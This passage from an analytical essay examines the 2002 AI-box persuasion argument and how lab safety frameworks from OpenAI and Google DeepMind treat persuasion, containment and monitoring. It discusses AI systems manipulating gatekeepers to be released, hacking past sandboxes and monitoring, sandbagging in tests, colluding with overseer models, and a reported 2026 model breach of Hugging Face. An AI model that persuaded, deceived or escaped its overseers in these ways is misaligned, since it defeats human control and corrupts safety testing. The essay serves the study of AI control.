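Yudkowsky and Soares came closest to announcing the change. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, they write that the idea of AI laboratories keeping advanced AI in a box now "seems rather quaint". They explicitly give up the assumption of a single channel, because laboratories connect their AIs to the internet and let them run arbitrary code, and smaller developers attach each new model to every tool they can. They give up the assumption of an attentive gatekeeper less directly, when they complain of "far too many AI interactions for effective human monitoring".

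They deserve credit for acknowledging this, but it did little to weaken their case. Person2 had accepted the single channel only for the sake of argument. If laboratories don't build the box, people who trusted in boxes can no longer rely on it. An AI with a browser has more ways out than one with a text terminal, so the warning that people will fail to contain it becomes stronger, although persuasion is no longer central to that warning.

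Yudkowsky and Soares say that people "often misunderstand" the argument against boxing as a claim that a smart enough AI could manipulate "even the most paranoid gatekeeper". They think it likely could, but their point is "more general": an AI that can affect the world through somebody like Alice is no longer safe, even if she never releases it.

It is hard to blame readers of the 2002 page for this misunderstanding. Person2 says there that a transhuman AI "would just convince you to let it out". That July, Yudkowsky wrote in a reply to the mailing list that the AI "could hack into the surrounding humans mentally" even if it respected every digital and physical precaution. Both statements are about what an AI can do to a gatekeeper's mind, whether or not people need its inventions.

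The more general point does have a precedent in 2002, however. One variant that Yudkowsky suggests for future games lets the AI also win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting "a Trojan Horse gift", with a third party reading the chat to judge whether this happened. He therefore knew that an AI could get out through something it gave people, although the standard game did not count this as a win.

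The supplement therefore restates the 2002 belief but revises the argument. In both texts, Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could probably persuade a determined gatekeeper, but this went from being his main case against boxing in 2002 to an aside by 2025. A gatekeeper who held out forever against a superintelligence would refute the claim that it could persuade anyone, but wouldn't affect the argument about Alice. Yudkowsky and Soares present the newer argument as their answer of fifteen years ago, which would be about 2010, and don't mention that Yudkowsky had given a different answer in 2002.

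They also still use a game as evidence. In a footnote, Yudkowsky writes that he "once demonstrated this" by winning a bet in which the gatekeeper risked $20 and he risked nothing. That does not match his earlier accounts, in which he was the one who stood to pay in the two 2002 games and later gatekeepers risked thousands of dollars. He may have misremembered the stakes after two decades. Whatever the stakes were, one win cannot show what the most paranoid gatekeeper would do, and the footnote omits the two gatekeepers who refused to let him out.

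The word "quaint" is now out of date, because after the summer's breaches at least one laboratory again presents containment as a normal part of its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a series of defences that begins during research, when the company aims to "contain models in sandboxed environments". It combines this with alignment, safeguards that block harmful uses, and monitoring.

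### Which kind of persuasion companies worry about

AI companies publish safety frameworks listing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection. In 2025 one leading company removed persuasion from its framework, and five months later another added it to its own.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each from low to critical.

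OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped persuasion on 15 April 2025 and gave two reasons. One was that the framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it:

- There is a plausible way for it to cause severe harm.
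- OpenAI can measure the ability behind it.
- The harm would reach the level defined as severe.
- People could not cause the same harm without advanced AI.
- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

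OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the removal the same day, and critics objected at once. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, a research leader at RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI was moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as an issue for society and regulators.

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. A campaign that slowly shifts voters' opinions would probably fail the last one, because the harm is gradual and people can change their minds again. But if a superintelligence persuades a gatekeeper to release it and nobody can recapture it, the harm might be severe and impossible to remedy. This risk would be more likely to fail on measurement, since nobody has a good test for it. The reasons OpenAI gave therefore suit mass influence much better than the 2002 claim. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*,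 a critique on LessWrong, makes a similar objection, describing OpenAI's concerns about persuasion as "mundane and reversible" and doubting that the danger will stay that way.

The framework still partly covers the persuasion of overseers. OpenAI created a list of risks that it studies but does not yet track, and two of them are closely related. One is a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, including social engineering "when needed". The other is its ability and tendency to undermine its safeguards, for example by deception or by colluding with the models that oversee it. An AI that talked an employee into giving it more access could fall under either, but OpenAI sets thresholds only for the risks it tracks. The framework describes technical escape in the most detail, warning that a model skilled at hacking might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and so weaken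 OpenAI's control over every other risk.

Google moved in the other direction. In September 2025 its AI laboratory announced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold covers models that somebody could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The laboratory also developed tests with human participants. In one design, researchers measure people's attitudes and then randomly assign them to no AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions (Google DeepMind, 2026). Afterwards they measure both attitudes and behaviour. This is a sensible way to study influence on the public, but it doesn't test whether an AI could persuade someone who has resolved to refuse.

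Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April as version 3.1, keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. It lists manipulation under misuse, where hostile people use the model to cause harm. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, version 3.1 was the only one the company issued without a press release.

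When a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google's rules require it to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level before offering the model to outsiders. They do not require this for internal use or further development. A model that had become dangerously manipulative could therefore keep talking to Google's staff, the nearest thing Google has to the gatekeepers in the 2002 claim, without special protection against manipulation.

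The framework has a separate level for models that might undermine human control, and this one extends to risky internal uses. A model reaches it by understanding its situation and being able to get around basic oversight well enough to be a threat. Persuading an overseer might be one way to get around oversight, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because the old one no longer fitted its systems. Astra's skill at hacking and the breach of Hugging Face prompted the rewrite. Two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework when it classified the new model.

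OpenAI also reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, one is human agency, and models should help users make their own decisions. This is relevant to persuasion, but again the people it protects are users.

Both companies mainly treat persuasion as a danger to the public. Neither has set a threshold for an AI persuading the people in charge of it, which is the only kind of persuasion the 2002 claim is about.

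### The seven assumptions compared

The last three rows of the table are the assumptions that people seldom list.

| Assumption | Source | What replaced it | When | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text channel | 2002 dialogue | Narrower channels in research papers, then tools and internet access in products | 2016–2017, then by 2025 | Yes, by If Anyone Builds It |
| One trusted gatekeeper | 2002 rules | Company committees, and users who approve an agent's actions | By 2025 | Partly; If Anyone Builds It says humans cannot monitor so many interactions |
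| A strategic adversary of superhuman ability | 2002 dialogue | For today's models, tests of what they can do and tend to do | 2025–2026 | Not given up for future AI; Yampolskiy defends it as the worst case |
| A private conversation | 2002 rules | Stored chats and automatic monitoring | Required for OpenAI's most capable training runs by August 2026 | OpenAI announced the monitoring, but not as a change to the old setting |
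| Only one AI | Implied in 2002 | Many agents, rival developers, and models that monitor other models | By 2026 | Yampolskiy called it a simplification in 2020, but kept it |
| Irreversible release | Implied in the 2002 rules | Access in stages, which a company can withdraw unless it has published the weights | By 2026 | No |
| No independent check | 2002 rules | Tests by developers and outsiders | By 2025 | No |

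Researchers gave reasons when they narrowed the text channel, and Yudkowsky and Soares later declared it obsolete, so it is unfair to say that this assumption was dropped silently. The criticism is fairest for the assumptions in the last two rows, which began as conveniences of a two-player game and which hardly anyone had defended as claims about real laboratories. They lapsed when companies began to test models and release them in stages, for reasons that had little to do with the games. Those who still cited the games as evidence were best placed to point this out, and the footnote in the supplement shows that Yudkowsky was still citing them without mentioning the change.

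The replacements are also less complete than they look in the table. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends whether to release a model, and a committee of the board oversees the process. But under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders can reject the group's advice, so a few people at the top still have much of the old gatekeeper's power. OpenAI also recognises in the framework that a model may behave differently in tests than in real use, which it calls sandbagging. Such behaviour is a modern form of the rule that let the AI player decide what every test would show.

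The assumption that a model acts in private held longer inside OpenAI than its customers might have guessed. OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, adding about 20 percent to the computing cost. Constantin reports that no such monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.
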